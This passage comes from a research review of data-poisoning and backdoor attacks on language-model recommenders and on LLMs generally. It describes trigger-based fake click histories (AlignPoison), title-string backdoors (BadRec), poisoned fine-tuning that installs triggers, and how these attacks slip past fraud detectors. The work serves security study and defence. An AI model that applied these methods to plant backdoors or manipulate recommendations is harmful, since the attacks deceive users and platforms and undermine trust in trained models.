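DDSP's results show that unpopular items can be promoted. Its 4.29% exposure on Beauty is about 50 times that of an average product in that catalogue. PUDA's top-ten exposure on its own, larger version of Beauty was 0.0405%, only about twice the average. Catalogue size can't explain a gap this large, which is the best sign in either paper that the LLaMA model might be harder to poison.

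But the attacks build their histories in very different ways. DDSP trains its stand-in to reduce

(score of an item the user likes − score of the target)²

summed over users and the items they like, so the stand-in comes to rate the target about as highly as the users' favourites. It then writes the fake histories, and the target has a good chance of appearing in many of them. PUDA's stand-in only imitates the victim, which hardly ever recommends the targets, and its histories must resemble the average customer's. DDSP's stand-in also had the same design as SASRec, whereas PUDA used a smaller model than its victim. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap.

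The LLaMA recommender may also favour popular items too strongly to recommend obscure ones often. Gao and colleagues tested the kind of model that Zhao and colleagues attacked, with ordinary fine-tuning and no self-play. On Steam, three games received 39% of its recommendations, and on Goodreads, 1,000 recommendations covered only 142 different books. They used a smaller LLaMA model and just 4,096 training examples, so the PUDA victim may have spread its recommendations more widely. Zhao and colleagues don't report how widely it spread them, or how often it recommended what real users went on to choose. A model that recommends badly could also give the targets little exposure without being robust.

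## Poisoned click histories in a recommender that generates item codes

In the LLaMA experiments the attacker changed titles and click histories together, so the results don't show how a language model responds to false histories alone. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one that edited titles in 2024) came closer to testing this. Its recommender runs on a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, but takes in and outputs item codes instead of titles. The attacker can only add fake histories. When 1% of the training histories were fake and ended in a target item, the targets gained almost nothing. When the fake histories also placed a bestseller just before the target, the target's top-ten hit rate rose by 10 to 43 percentage points among users who had just interacted with that bestseller.

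Companies already use recommenders of this kind. Kong, Sheng and colleagues (2025) report in *MiniOneRec* that one of them, OneRec, runs on Kuaishou, a video platform with 400 million daily users. They built a similar open-source system, and Zhang and colleagues modelled the recommender they attacked on both systems.

### From a product description to three codes

Rajput, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval*, introduced the generation of semantic IDs as a way to recommend items, and MiniOneRec builds its codes in much the same way. A frozen text encoder turns an item's title and description into a vector. The system then uses three codebooks, each a list of 256 reference vectors. It finds the nearest vector in the first codebook, records that vector's number as the first code, subtracts the vector, and repeats the process with the remainder:

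c_l = the k that minimises ‖r_l − e_k‖

r_(l+1) = r_l − e_(c_l)

Here r_0 is the item's vector and e_k is entry k of the codebook at level l. Suppose each vector has two numbers, and the first codebook contains entry 7 at (1, 0) and entry 8 at (0, 1). The second contains entry 3 at (0, 0.4) and entry 5 at (0, 0), and the third contains entry 9 at (−0.1, 0) and entry 2 at (0.1, 0).

| Item | Vector | First code | Remainder | Second code | Remainder | Third code |
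|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | (0.9, 0.4) | 7 | (−0.1, 0.4) | 3 | (−0.1, 0) | 9 |
| Teapot | (1.1, 0.1) | 7 | (0.1, 0.1) | 5 | (0.1, 0.1) | 2 |

The kettle becomes 7-3-9 and the teapot 7-5-2. They share the first number, which represents the broad kind of product, and differ in the later numbers, which represent detail. In a real example from Zhang and colleagues' data, a digital angle gauge has the code 104-196-253 and a digital caliper has 104-186-66.

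Three codebooks of 256 entries each allow about 16.8 million sequences, but two items with very similar descriptions can still get the same sequence. Rajput and colleagues add a fourth number to tell such items apart.

### How the model generates an item, and where behaviour comes in

The recommender writes each user's history as a string of these codes and asks the language model for the next item. The model outputs one code at a time, so the probability of the kettle after history H is

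P(7 | H) · P(3 | H, 7) · P(9 | H, 7, 3)

If these are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the kettle's probability is 3%. To produce a list, the system uses beam search, which keeps the most probable partial sequences at each step. Kong and colleagues also block any sequence that doesn't belong to a real item.

The recommender that Zhang and colleagues attack uses item codes derived from content alone. That content is text for the two Amazon datasets, Industrial and Office, and also includes images and speech for MicroLens, a set of short videos. The collaborative signal enters only when the language model trains on user histories, first by predicting the next item and then by reinforcement learning. In Kong and colleagues' version of the reinforcement learning stage, the reward is for generating the item the user actually chose next. A fake history that stayed in the data for both stages would therefore push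 the model towards the attacker's target twice.

Other systems use behaviour data to build the codes themselves. *IDs That Mean Something* (Li, Salah and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to do this, such as quantising vectors learned from clicks or fine-tuning content vectors on behaviour before quantising them. *From Interests to Semantic IDs* (2026) gives the example of LETTER, which trains the code-building step with recommendation data. Fake accounts could change an item's codes in such systems. Zhang and colleagues' experiments don't test this risk because they keep the codes fixed.

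Codes also spread the effect of a fake click less than the text vectors in the earlier toy calculation, where a fake click on the kettle raised the teapot's score by 90% as much as the kettle's. Here a fake click on the kettle raises P(7 | H), which helps both products. But the probabilities at each step add up to one, so raising P(3 | H, 7) for the kettle takes probability away from the teapot's second code. A fake click on one product therefore doesn't necessarily raise the probability of another that differs from it in any code.

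It's less clear how much the model's knowledge of language can help it judge a history. A pretrained model initially has no meaning attached to a code such as 104. Kong and colleagues added training tasks that translate between codes and ordinary text. Their full system ranked the user's next item in the top ten 15.5% of the time on Industrial and 16.3% on Office, compared with 11.3% and 12.0% for a version that started from random weights and lacked the translation tasks. The gap therefore mixes the benefits of pretraining and translation. Zhang and colleagues describe training only on next items. If they didn't include translation tasks, their model had little basis for detecting that a sequence of products makes no sense.

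### One extra item in each fake history

In their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues made 1% of the training histories fake. The targets came from the least popular 20% of items. In one version, each fake history consisted of randomly chosen items followed by a target. This raised the targets' top-ten hit rate by 0.1 percentage points on Industrial, 0.0 on Office and 1.3 on MicroLens.

The other version inserted one more item, a trigger, between the random items and the target. Each target had its own trigger, chosen from the 20 most popular items. The gains were now 43.3, 33.5 and 9.8 points.

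These figures cover only test histories that end in the trigger. Zhang and colleagues cut real histories off right after a target's trigger, checked whether the target appeared in the top ten for a clean model and a poisoned one, and reported the difference. They tested the attack without triggers the same way, so its near-zero gains don't measure overall exposure either.

One such history from Industrial contains cutting oil, a digital angle gauge and the trigger, a digital caliper. The clean model ranked a humidity monitor first and did not include the target, a metal clamp for hoses and ducts, in its top 50. After a poisoning attack with 0.5% fake histories, the model ranked the clamp first.

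Most users have not just clicked the trigger, so the effect on overall exposure is far smaller. The most popular trigger on Industrial accounts for a little over 2,300 of about 45,000 interactions, or about 5%. If 5% of users had just clicked it and nobody else saw any change, a gain of 43.3 points among those users would add 2.2 points overall. For a trigger with 500 appearances, the overall gain would be about 0.5 points. Even that gain is valuable to the seller of an obscure product, since an average item in this catalogue of 3,686 appears in 0.27% of users' top tens.

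Zhang and colleagues prepared a set of test histories without the trigger but don't report the target's exposure for them. They acknowledge that a gain on triggered histories doesn't prove that the target stays hidden on others. The attack may promote the target more widely than the seller intended, which could help her or make her easier to catch.

### Why the trigger makes such a difference

Much of the effect comes from the number of fake histories per target. If each history is one training example, the two Amazon datasets each had about 360 to 400 fake histories at the 1% rate. Zhang and colleagues used at most 20 targets, so each target got roughly 18 or more.

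Without a trigger, those 18 histories place the target after 18 different random items. The model learns that the target is slightly more popular than before, but doesn't learn to associate it with any particular context. With a trigger, the target follows the same item in all 18 histories. A bestseller used as the trigger may appear hundreds of times in the real data, but people's next choices are probably spread across many products. If no other product follows it more than ten times, 18 repetitions are enough to make the target its most common successor.

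A recommender can learn such a link without any knowledge of language. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) describes an earlier attack in which fake users visit pairs of items together to fool recommenders that use rules about which items people view together. In the new experiment, a pretrained language model did not prevent the recommender from learning the same kind of false link.

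The share of fake users was probably much higher than 1%. The published totals for one dataset, apparently Industrial, are 7,694 users and 45,324 interactions. Zhang and colleagues say they split the interactions 8:1:1, which would leave about 36,260 for training, but they report 36,619. The extra 359 are almost exactly 1%, so they may be the fake histories. If each came from its own account, the attacker controlled accounts equal to 4.7% of the real users. That is close to the roughly 5% that Lin and colleagues used in their small datasets, and almost a hundred times IndirectAD's smallest share. The accounts would take little effort to run, because each needs only about four clicks in the main attack.

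### Choosing what comes before the trigger

AlignPoison, the full attack, replaces the random items with ones chosen by querying the recommender. Suppose the seller wants her kettle to appear after a popular coffee maker. She tests short histories on the recommender to find ones that already lead it to suggest the coffee maker, such as a grinder followed by paper filters. She prefers histories made of items that the recommender suggests often, which she takes as a sign of popularity. Her fake accounts then click the grinder, the filters, the coffee maker and the kettle.

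These histories resemble those of real people who reach the coffee maker, so the model is more likely to apply what it learned to them. The table shows the percentage-point gain in the target's top-ten hit rate on triggered histories.

| Dataset | Fake share of histories | Random items, no trigger | Random items, then trigger | AlignPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 0.5% | 0.3 | 19.9 | 36.7 |
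| Industrial | 1% | 0.1 | 43.3 | 52.4 |
| Office | 0.5% | 0.0 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| Office | 1% | 0.0 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| MicroLens | 0.5% | 0.0 | 11.3 | 23.2 |
| MicroLens | 1% | 1.3 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

Choosing the earlier items carefully helped most at the lower rate. On Office at 1%, random items did just as well overall and slightly better at getting the target into the top five (31.5 against 29.6 points). Doubling the number of fake histories did not help on MicroLens with either method.

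Zhang and colleagues say the weakness depends on how the model generates codes, but the evidence is mixed. The Office results support their view. Random items gave a top-three gain of 10.0 points there, while choosing items that already led the model to the trigger raised it to 11.2, and adding a preference for popular items raised it to 16.6. Popularity alone gave 4.8. But on the two Amazon datasets at 1%, most of the effect came from the trigger alone, and a recommender that doesn't generate codes might have learned the same link.

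The attack doesn't require many queries. With 100 queries on MicroLens, the seller would gain 22.5 points, almost as much as with the full search, and with 20 she would still gain 18.4. Using one item before the trigger instead of two reduced the gain from 23.2 to 17.5 points, while a third item added only 0.4 points.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced Qwen with Llama-3.2-1B on MicroLens at the 0.5% rate. AlignPoison's gain fell from 23.2 to 18.7 points, but the gain from random items followed by the trigger rose from 11.3 to 13.6, so neither language model was consistently harder to poison. Both were pretrained, so the test doesn't show what pretraining contributed.

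### The same model under general and conditional promotion

The appendix repeats the comparison with three other ways of choosing the earlier items. Zhang and colleagues adapted one from Bandwagon and another from Zhao and colleagues' DDSP. The third, Co-occurrence, uses items that real users combine with the target. Adding the trigger increased the top-ten gain by 3.9 to 43.2 points for all four methods, on all three datasets and at both rates.

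Without the trigger, nearly all the gains were below about 2 points. The main exception was Bandwagon on Industrial, which gained 9.5 points at the 0.5% rate and 3.2 at 1%. Bandwagon fills its histories with popular items, and the triggers are among the most popular, so some of its histories may have contained a trigger by accident.

The exact ranking of these other methods deserves little weight. With the trigger, Bandwagon and Co-occurrence have identical results on Industrial at 1% for all five list lengths, and DDSP's gains for the top 10, 20 and 50 are exactly 0.6 points above those of random items at both rates. Independent experiments would rarely produce such regular numbers. The Bandwagon and Co-occurrence figures are all multiples of 1/75, which suggests that Industrial had only about 75 triggered test histories. The gap between 0.1 and 43.3 points is too large for the small sample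 to matter, but AlignPoison's lead over random items at 1% would amount to only about seven histories.

With the same share of fake histories, this recommender appeared robust to general promotion but fragile to conditional promotion, where the target should appear after a particular item. The earlier tests of fake accounts on RecFormer, TALLRec and CoLLM used attacks designed for general promotion, so even a reliable null result there would not show that these models resist a false link between two products.

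### Ordinary users and fraud detectors

To see whether the attack harms ordinary recommendations, Zhang and colleagues took histories that didn't end in a trigger and measured how often the user's real next item appeared in the top ten.

| Dataset | Clean | 0.5% fake histories | 1% fake histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 8% | 10% | 9% |
| Office | 13% | 15% | 12% |
| MicroLens | 6% | 4% | 5% |

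Zhang and colleagues call the drop on MicroLens minor, though a fall from 6% to 4% is a loss of about a third. On the other two datasets, the model became more accurate at the lower rate. Fake histories are unlikely to improve recommendations, so differences of this size probably reflect variation between training runs.

They also tried to detect the fake histories in two ways. The first was an existing fraud detector, FAP, which starts from a few suspicious users and spreads suspicion through the network of users and items. They set it to flag 1% of real users, and it flagged between 0.0% and 1.2% of the fake ones, so it did about as well as picking accounts at random. They don't report how FAP did against the simpler attacks, so it may work badly on these data whatever the attack.

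The second detector measured how unusual a history was in the model's internal vectors. It rated a fake history as more unusual than a real one 88% to 94% of the time for Bandwagon and 64% to 71% of the time for AlignPoison, compared with 50% for guessing. The detector used only the part of the history up to the trigger, which AlignPoison selects to resemble normal behaviour, and not the step from trigger to target.

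That step is the obvious place to look for signs of the attack. In the MicroLens data, each target originally appears only one to five times, so a sudden run of histories in which it follows the same bestseller should stand out. Mao and colleagues tested a detector based on repeated pairs against IndirectAD, with moderate success. Zhang and colleagues tried nothing similar and leave a systematic study of defences to others.

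### What ID-based models do under similar attacks

Zhang and colleagues ask whether code-generating recommenders inherit, reduce or increase the risks of older sequential ones. They can't tell from their experiments, which include no ID-based model.

DDSP allows a rough comparison for general promotion. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on the ID-based SASRec, it put an unpopular item in the top ten for 4% to 6% of users when fake users equaled 1% of real ones. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the code generator, with 1% of histories fake and no trigger, it added 2.1 points on Industrial, 0.3 on Office and 0.2 on MicroLens. This is weak evidence that the code generator is harder to poison in general. But Zhao and colleagues used other datasets, promoted a single item and measured exposure across all users, while Zhang and colleagues shared the fake histories among several targets. Zhang and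 colleagues' adapted DDSP may also be weaker than the original.

Evidence on conditional promotion in ID-based models comes from attacks that work differently. IndirectAD links a target item to a second item, but Mao and colleagues tested it on models that ignore click order, and they measured exposure among all the intended users instead of only those who had just clicked the second item.

In *Attacking Pre-trained Recommendation*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2023) planted an attack in SASRec that depends on the user's profile. In their scenario, a company trains a recommender on clicks and then supplies it to a shopping platform. During training, the company replaces the correct next item with a target item half of the time, but only for users in a chosen group. It also supplies vectors that represent each user's profile, so the recommender can distinguish the groups.

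On one dataset, the chosen group was people aged 20 to 30, and there were 300 target items. With ten places in each recommendation list, those items could average at most 3.33% exposure each. They averaged 3.30% in the chosen group, filling almost every place, and 0.07% among everyone else. When the platform trained its own profile vectors, their average exposure was 1.27% in the chosen group and 0.12% among everyone else.

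An ID-based sequence model can therefore learn to promote items in one context and hide them in another. But this attacker controlled the training of the whole model, so we can't infer from the result how many fake accounts an outside attacker would need to do the same.

The missing comparison would be fairly easy to run, because Kong and colleagues have already trained SASRec, the pretrained code generator and the version with random starting weights on Industrial and Office. Adding the same few hundred fake histories to the training data of all three would show whether the false link depends on generating codes, and whether pretraining makes it weaker or stronger.

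## Whether pretrained knowledge dilutes or amplifies poisoned fine-tuning data

AlignPoison was tested only on pretrained models, so the results don't show whether pretraining weakened the false link between two products, strengthened it or had no effect.

One hypothesis is that pretrained knowledge dilutes the poisoned data. A language model has processed a great deal of text about products such as kettles and novels before it is trained on any clicks, and fine-tuning then changes it only slightly, often through LoRA's small added matrices. If fake accounts suggest that readers of crime novels want one particular kettle, these small updates are unlikely to outweigh what the model already associates with crime novels.

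Pretrained knowledge could instead amplify poisoned data. TALLRec learned something about film preferences from 64 examples, while ID-based models learned almost nothing from the same number. A model that learns from so few examples may also learn a false pattern from a handful of poisoned ones.

Pretrained knowledge could dilute some attacks and amplify others. It might weaken the effect of a poisoned claim that contradicts it, but not of an unrelated rule, such as "recommend any film with this odd word in its title". Most of the direct evidence concerns rules like this.

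### A string in the title that overrides taste

Ning, Fan and Li (2025), in *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations*, planted a rule of this kind in LLaRA, a recommender that mixes text with IDs. In their attack, BadRec, the attacker adds a trigger string to the titles of several items. The attacker then creates fake users whose histories are random clicks or copies of real histories, and sets an item with the trigger as the next item in each history. The platform fine-tunes its recommender on real and fake examples together. Fake examples made up 1% of the training set.

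The triggers were a character code ("U+0D2E"), a word ("Ethereal") and a short sentence, each placed either at the end of the title or at a random position. To test the backdoor, Ning and colleagues gave the model a user's history and a list of candidate items, with the trigger added to one candidate chosen at random. They counted how often the model recommended that candidate. The table gives the range of these rates, in per cent, over the six combinations of trigger and position.

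| Dataset | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, poisoned model | Clean model picks the triggered item | Poisoned model picks the triggered item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM (music artists) | 47.5 | 46.7–52.1 | 0.8–7.4 | 98.4–100 |
| ML1M (films) | 41.1 | 43.2–47.4 | 0–1.1 | 95.7–100 |
| Steam (video games) | 40.5 | 42.9–47.4 | 1.2–3.0 | 99.4–99.7 |

Accuracy (the share of valid answers that name the item the user chose next) rose in 17 of the 18 poisoned models, probably because of variation between training runs.

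The clean model's rates matter because an odd string might lead a language model to recommend an item even without poisoning. These rates are reported in the tests of defences, not in the main table of attack results. Ning and colleagues don't state how many candidates each prompt contained, only that their settings follow LLaRA's, so the success rate from random guessing is unknown. This is unimportant because the same strings on the same kind of list got an item recommended in at most 7.4% of tests before poisoning and at least 95.7% afterwards.

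The test sets were small, with the reported fractions implying about 122 cases for LastFM, 95 for ML1M and 1,186 for Steam. The lowest success rate, 95.7% on ML1M, is therefore 89 of 93 valid answers. The ML1M count is odd, because the standard dataset of that name has 6,040 users, and 95 is about a tenth of the 943 users in the smaller ML-100K. These problems don't undermine the main result, but differences of one or two percentage points between triggers aren't meaningful.

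If Ning and colleagues used the common split of eight parts for training and one for testing, poisoning 1% of the data meant about ten poisoned examples on LastFM and 96 on Steam. On LastFM, about ten examples would then have been enough to make the model ignore a user's taste almost every time.

### Knowledge of language did not expose the trigger

Ning and colleagues added an instruction to LLaRA's prompt to pay attention to perturbations in item titles, but the poisoned model still recommended the triggered item in 95% to 100% of tests. This comes close to testing whether a language model can recognise that "Braveheart_Ethereal" is a strange film title and disregard the extra word.

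They also used a general-purpose language model to flag suspicious titles, which they removed from the candidate lists. With only its general knowledge of language, the model flagged so many legitimate titles that the recommender's accuracy fell to between 7% and 24% in the tests with word and sentence triggers. After training on titles with artificial triggers, the detector reduced accuracy much less and cut the attack's success to almost zero for the character code, at most 9% for the sentence, and 15% to 52% for the word "Ethereal".

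Rewriting every title with another language model cut the character code's success rate to 10% or less. The word "Ethereal" still worked in 43% to 86% of tests, perhaps because it is an ordinary word that a paraphrase can keep.

### One poisoned example in sixteen

Ning and colleagues also attacked TALLRec. They trained it on 16 examples, one of which (6.25%) was poisoned. They counted an attack as successful if adding the trigger to a title changed TALLRec's answer from "No" to "Yes", and they report success with all three kinds of trigger.

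This is weaker evidence for amplification than a single poisoned example suggests, because that example made up six times as large a share of the training data as in the LLaRA test. TALLRec's tendency to answer "Yes" also varied widely between datasets in the 2024 tests of fake accounts. After training on only 16 examples, many changes to a title might change its answer. Ning and colleagues don't report testing a different odd string that never appeared in training, which would be a useful control.

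BadRec shows that a fine-tuned language-model recommender can learn a false rule from little data. It doesn't show that pretraining is the reason, because both victim models were pretrained and Ning and colleagues didn't test copies without pretraining. The rule is also very easy, since the model only has to find a string in the prompt and choose the title that contains it.

The result also cannot show that language-model recommenders are less robust than ID-based ones at an equal poisoning rate, because a title trigger has no equivalent in a model that reads only IDs.

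In BadRec, the triggered item was already on the list of candidates. A site with a million products would need an earlier stage to choose that list, and the backdoor would not help a seller whose item that stage left out.

### The same 250 documents in ever more clean data

A direct way to test whether clean data dilutes poisoned data is to fix the number of poisoned examples and add more clean ones. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this for language models in general in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

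Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. Three runs per setting produced 72 models in total.

The attack needed more than 100 poisoned documents at every model size, and 250 were always enough. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. The attack worked about as well on the largest model even though it was trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the 600-million-parameter model.

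These models were trained from scratch, so the result concerns dilution by clean data, not by earlier knowledge. A smaller test comes closer to measuring the effect of earlier knowledge. Souly and colleagues took three saved versions of Pythia, an openly available language model with 6.9 billion parameters, from about a quarter, half and almost all of the way through pretraining. They trained each version on batches of poisoned text to switch from English to German after a trigger, using the same learning rate (the size of each training step).

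All three versions reached a high success rate after four batches. The last had about four times as much pretraining as the first and was no harder to poison. This is the best evidence here against the idea that more pretraining dilutes poison. But a model a quarter of the way through pretraining has already learned a lot, so the test includes no model close to random starting weights. Also, switching to German doesn't contradict anything the model has learned about the world, whereas a false preference for a kettle might.

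### Fifty to ninety examples during fine-tuning

Poisoned data usually enters recommenders during fine-tuning, and Souly and colleagues also tested that stage. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and the amount of clean data made little difference.

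The German test was repeated on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the trigger work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest.

The required number does grow a little with the dataset. Souly and colleagues fitted this formula to the GPT-3.5-turbo results, where n is the number of training examples and β the number of poisoned ones:

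ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

According to the formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to a million would raise the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about a fifth. But a million is ten times the size of the largest dataset the researchers tested, and they warn that other formulas could fit the data equally well.

The dilution hypothesis holds up better when updates are small. When Souly and colleagues reduced GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% attack success rose from 20 to 90. Attacks on Llama also required more poisoned examples at lower learning rates. A platform could lower the learning rate as a defence, but the model would then also learn real users' preferences more slowly.

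Clean training after the poisoning can also weaken a backdoor. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Training a poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo on 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate to below 30%. A recommender trained every day on new, real clicks might likewise stop responding to a trigger, unless the attacker keeps supplying fake clicks.

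However, the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoor attacks on instruction-tuned models that stayed highly effective after further fine-tuning on other datasets.

### When clean data makes the poison stronger

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, clean data mostly did not weaken the attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which clean data made the attack much stronger.

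In one test, Clarke and colleagues told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of its answers, none of which contained a German word. A second copy fine-tuned on these answers alone never replied in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the new copy answered 72% of questions in German if the prompt mentioned Michael, and none if it didn't. Training for more steps on the 5,000 poisoned answers alone did not have this effect.

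The number lists rely on a hidden similarity between two copies of the same model, but a test by Clarke and colleagues doesn't. They fine-tuned models on 600 requests for bird names from a user named Michael, each answered with an outdated name from an 1838 book. When Michael asked general questions, the models wrote like someone from the 19th century in at most 10% of answers. When the training data also included 20,000 requests from other users, answered with modern bird names, the rate rose to 72% for Qwen3-8B and 77% for Gemma-3-4b-it. With only 100 old names in a dataset of the same total size, Gemma's rate was 8%, so the effect still required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

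The added examples have to resemble the poisoned ones in task and format to produce the effect; unrelated instructions did not produce it. A recommender's training data meet this condition almost by definition, since real and fake histories have the same format.

### Why clean histories might dilute a preference but not a trigger

Clarke and colleagues explain their results with a regression model. A simplified version with invented numbers shows what the explanation would imply for a recommender. Suppose the model's tendency to recommend the attacker's item is the sum of two parts: a, which applies to every prompt, and b, which applies only when the trigger is present. Poisoned examples push the total towards 1, and clean examples, which never contain the trigger, push it towards 0. Training then minimises

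N_p (1 − a − b)² + N_c a² + λ (a² + b²)

where N_p and N_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The last term pulls a and b back towards zero, their values before fine-tuning, and λ sets the strength of this pull.

With ten poisoned examples, no clean ones and λ = 1, a and b are both 0.48, because the training data can't separate the task's effect from the trigger's. Adding 990 clean examples lowers a, the task's part, almost to zero and raises b, the trigger's part, to 0.91. Clarke and colleagues tested their models on questions unrelated to the training task, where only the trigger's part would count, and that part almost doubles. A recommender is tested on the same task it was trained on, so both parts count, and their total hardly changes, from 0.95 to 0.91. But the clean examples remove the effect from prompts without the trigger, which makes the backdoor harder to notice.

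A plain fake-user attack has no trigger, so only a is left, and the solution becomes

a = N_p / (N_p + N_c + λ)

The table compares the two attacks, each with ten poisoned examples.

| Clean examples | Pull towards the pretrained model (λ) | Tendency to recommend the item, with a trigger | Tendency to recommend the item, no trigger in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.010 |
| 99,990 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.0001 |
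| 990 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| 99,990 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.0001 |

Without a trigger, the effect of poisoning depends on the attacker's share of the data, and a hundred times as much honest data cuts the effect to a hundredth. With a trigger, adding honest data makes no difference because no honest example contradicts the rule that the poisoned examples teach. The effect then depends on the number of poisoned examples relative to λ.

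The dilution hypothesis is partly a claim that λ is large in a pretrained model. If λ is large, ten poisoned examples would have little effect even with a trigger, but so would ten honest examples of a new fashion. TALLRec's quick learning from 64 examples suggests that λ is small, at least for patterns the model is well prepared to learn.

This is a linear model with two numbers, and real fine-tuning differs from it. It can't reproduce the way the poison's effect faded when Souly and colleagues put clean examples after the poisoned ones. It also starts from zero, whereas a pretrained model already associates some products with each other, and those associations could help an attacker whose false preference is plausible.

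AlignPoison's triggers fall between the two columns. They were popular items, so many honest histories also contained them, followed by other items. If a platform grew tenfold, the number of honest histories containing a given bestseller would probably grow tenfold too, and the attacker would need more fake ones to compete. A trigger word that no honest seller uses avoids this problem.

### Biased answers about fast food

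A trigger can also be an ordinary phrase. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBackdoor*, fine-tuned chat models to recommend McDonald's whenever a request contained "fast food". These models had no user histories or catalogue, so they were recommenders only in a loose sense. The table shows the attack's success rate, in per cent, by the number of poisoned examples added to 1,000 clean ones.

| Poisoned examples | Share of training examples | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
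|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 60.7 | 46.3 | 30.8 |
| 50 | 4.8% | 66.1 | 74.1 | 62.8 |
| 100 | 9.1% | 89.0 | 92.8 | 82.5 |
| 200 | 16.7% | 96.3 | 94.2 | 94.7 |

Attack success rose steadily with the amount of poisoned data. Because the clean data stayed at 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data rose together, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

The figures for ten examples are hard to interpret because McDonald's is an obvious answer to a question about fast food, and the results table has no row for a clean model. On Qwen, two older attacks that Li and colleagues ran for comparison both scored 30.09% with ten examples, close to the 30.84% for their own. Much of that 30% may be what the model would have answered without poisoning. If so, pretrained knowledge helped the attacker, but only because the attacker chose a company that the model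 already associated with fast food, and it would not help someone promote an unknown product.

### Larger models and poisoned data

If pretrained knowledge amplifies poisoned fine-tuning data, larger models should be easier to poison, since they tend to learn more from each example. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports this pattern for poison in the pretraining data. The attack's success rose with every increase in model size from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, with no sign of levelling off. The payload, however, was a fixed string, which is much simpler to learn than a change in preferences.

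Souly and colleagues found no such rise. The same number of poisoned documents worked about equally well in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. But the larger models also had more clean data, so greater sensitivity to each poisoned document could have offset a small amount of dilution. They suggest this possibility, and their results can't rule it out.

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) offers support for both hypotheses. It argues for dilution on the grounds that larger and more varied pretraining weakens the link between a trigger and the attacker's behaviour, because roughly 10,000 poisoned examples are negligible beside the pretraining data. A model with little later training tends to revert to what it learned first. In support of amplification, the paper reports that attacks succeeded less often on small models such as Qwen3-1.7B, and argues that larger models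 are better at recognising patterns, and therefore triggers.

These two claims are compatible if pretraining and size have opposite effects. Those effects are hard to separate because larger models usually get more pretraining, and models from different families differ in many other ways.

Damage to ordinary performance is a separate matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative loss Δ roughly followed

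Δ ≈ C ε^a

where ε is the corrupted share of the data. Both C and a rose with model size. A higher C means more damage, but a higher a means that the damage shrinks faster as ε gets smaller. Suppose a small model has C = 1 and a = 0.5, and a large one has C = 2 and a = 1. With half the data corrupted, the large model loses more (1.0 against 0.71), while with a tenth corrupted it loses less (0.20 against 0.32). A larger model could therefore be more fragile in heavily corrupted data and sturdier in lightly corrupted data. These invented numbers only illustrate the formula, and Halder and colleagues did not test backdoors or promotion.

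### A fixed share or a fixed number on a large platform

The larger the platform, the more it matters whether an attack needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of examples. If a recommender trains on one million user histories, an attack that needs 1% of the data requires 10,000 fake histories. An attack that needs 250 fake histories requires 0.025% of the data, which is half the smallest share that IndirectAD used.

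| Training histories | Fake histories at 1% | 250 fake histories as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 25% |
| 25,000 | 250 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.025% |

Poisoning 1% of the histories is easier for an attacker than poisoning 250 of them if the dataset has fewer than 25,000 histories, and harder if it has more. Most recommender experiments use small datasets, where a small percentage is also a small number of accounts, so their results don't show which requirement would apply to a platform with millions of users.

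The figure of 250 documents can't be applied directly to recommenders. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, while a history of nine product titles might contain 100 to 200. The number of examples needed also varies with the model, the training settings and the behaviour: BadRec probably needed only about ten on LastFM, while GPT-3.5-turbo needed 50 to 90. All of these attacks relied on a trigger. For ordinary promotion, which has no trigger, the regression above suggests that the poisoned share of the training data would still matter.

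BadRec, AlignPoison and PUDA all set the amount of poison as a share of the data. None held the number of fake histories fixed while adding honest ones, so they don't support the claim that a constant number is enough to poison a recommender however much honest data it is trained on. Ning and colleagues could easily test this with BadRec by keeping about ten poisoned examples and increasing the honest ones from 1,000 to 10,000 and then 100,000. If the trigger still worked, they could repeat the test with fake histories that promote a single item without a trigger.

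### Changing only the starting weights

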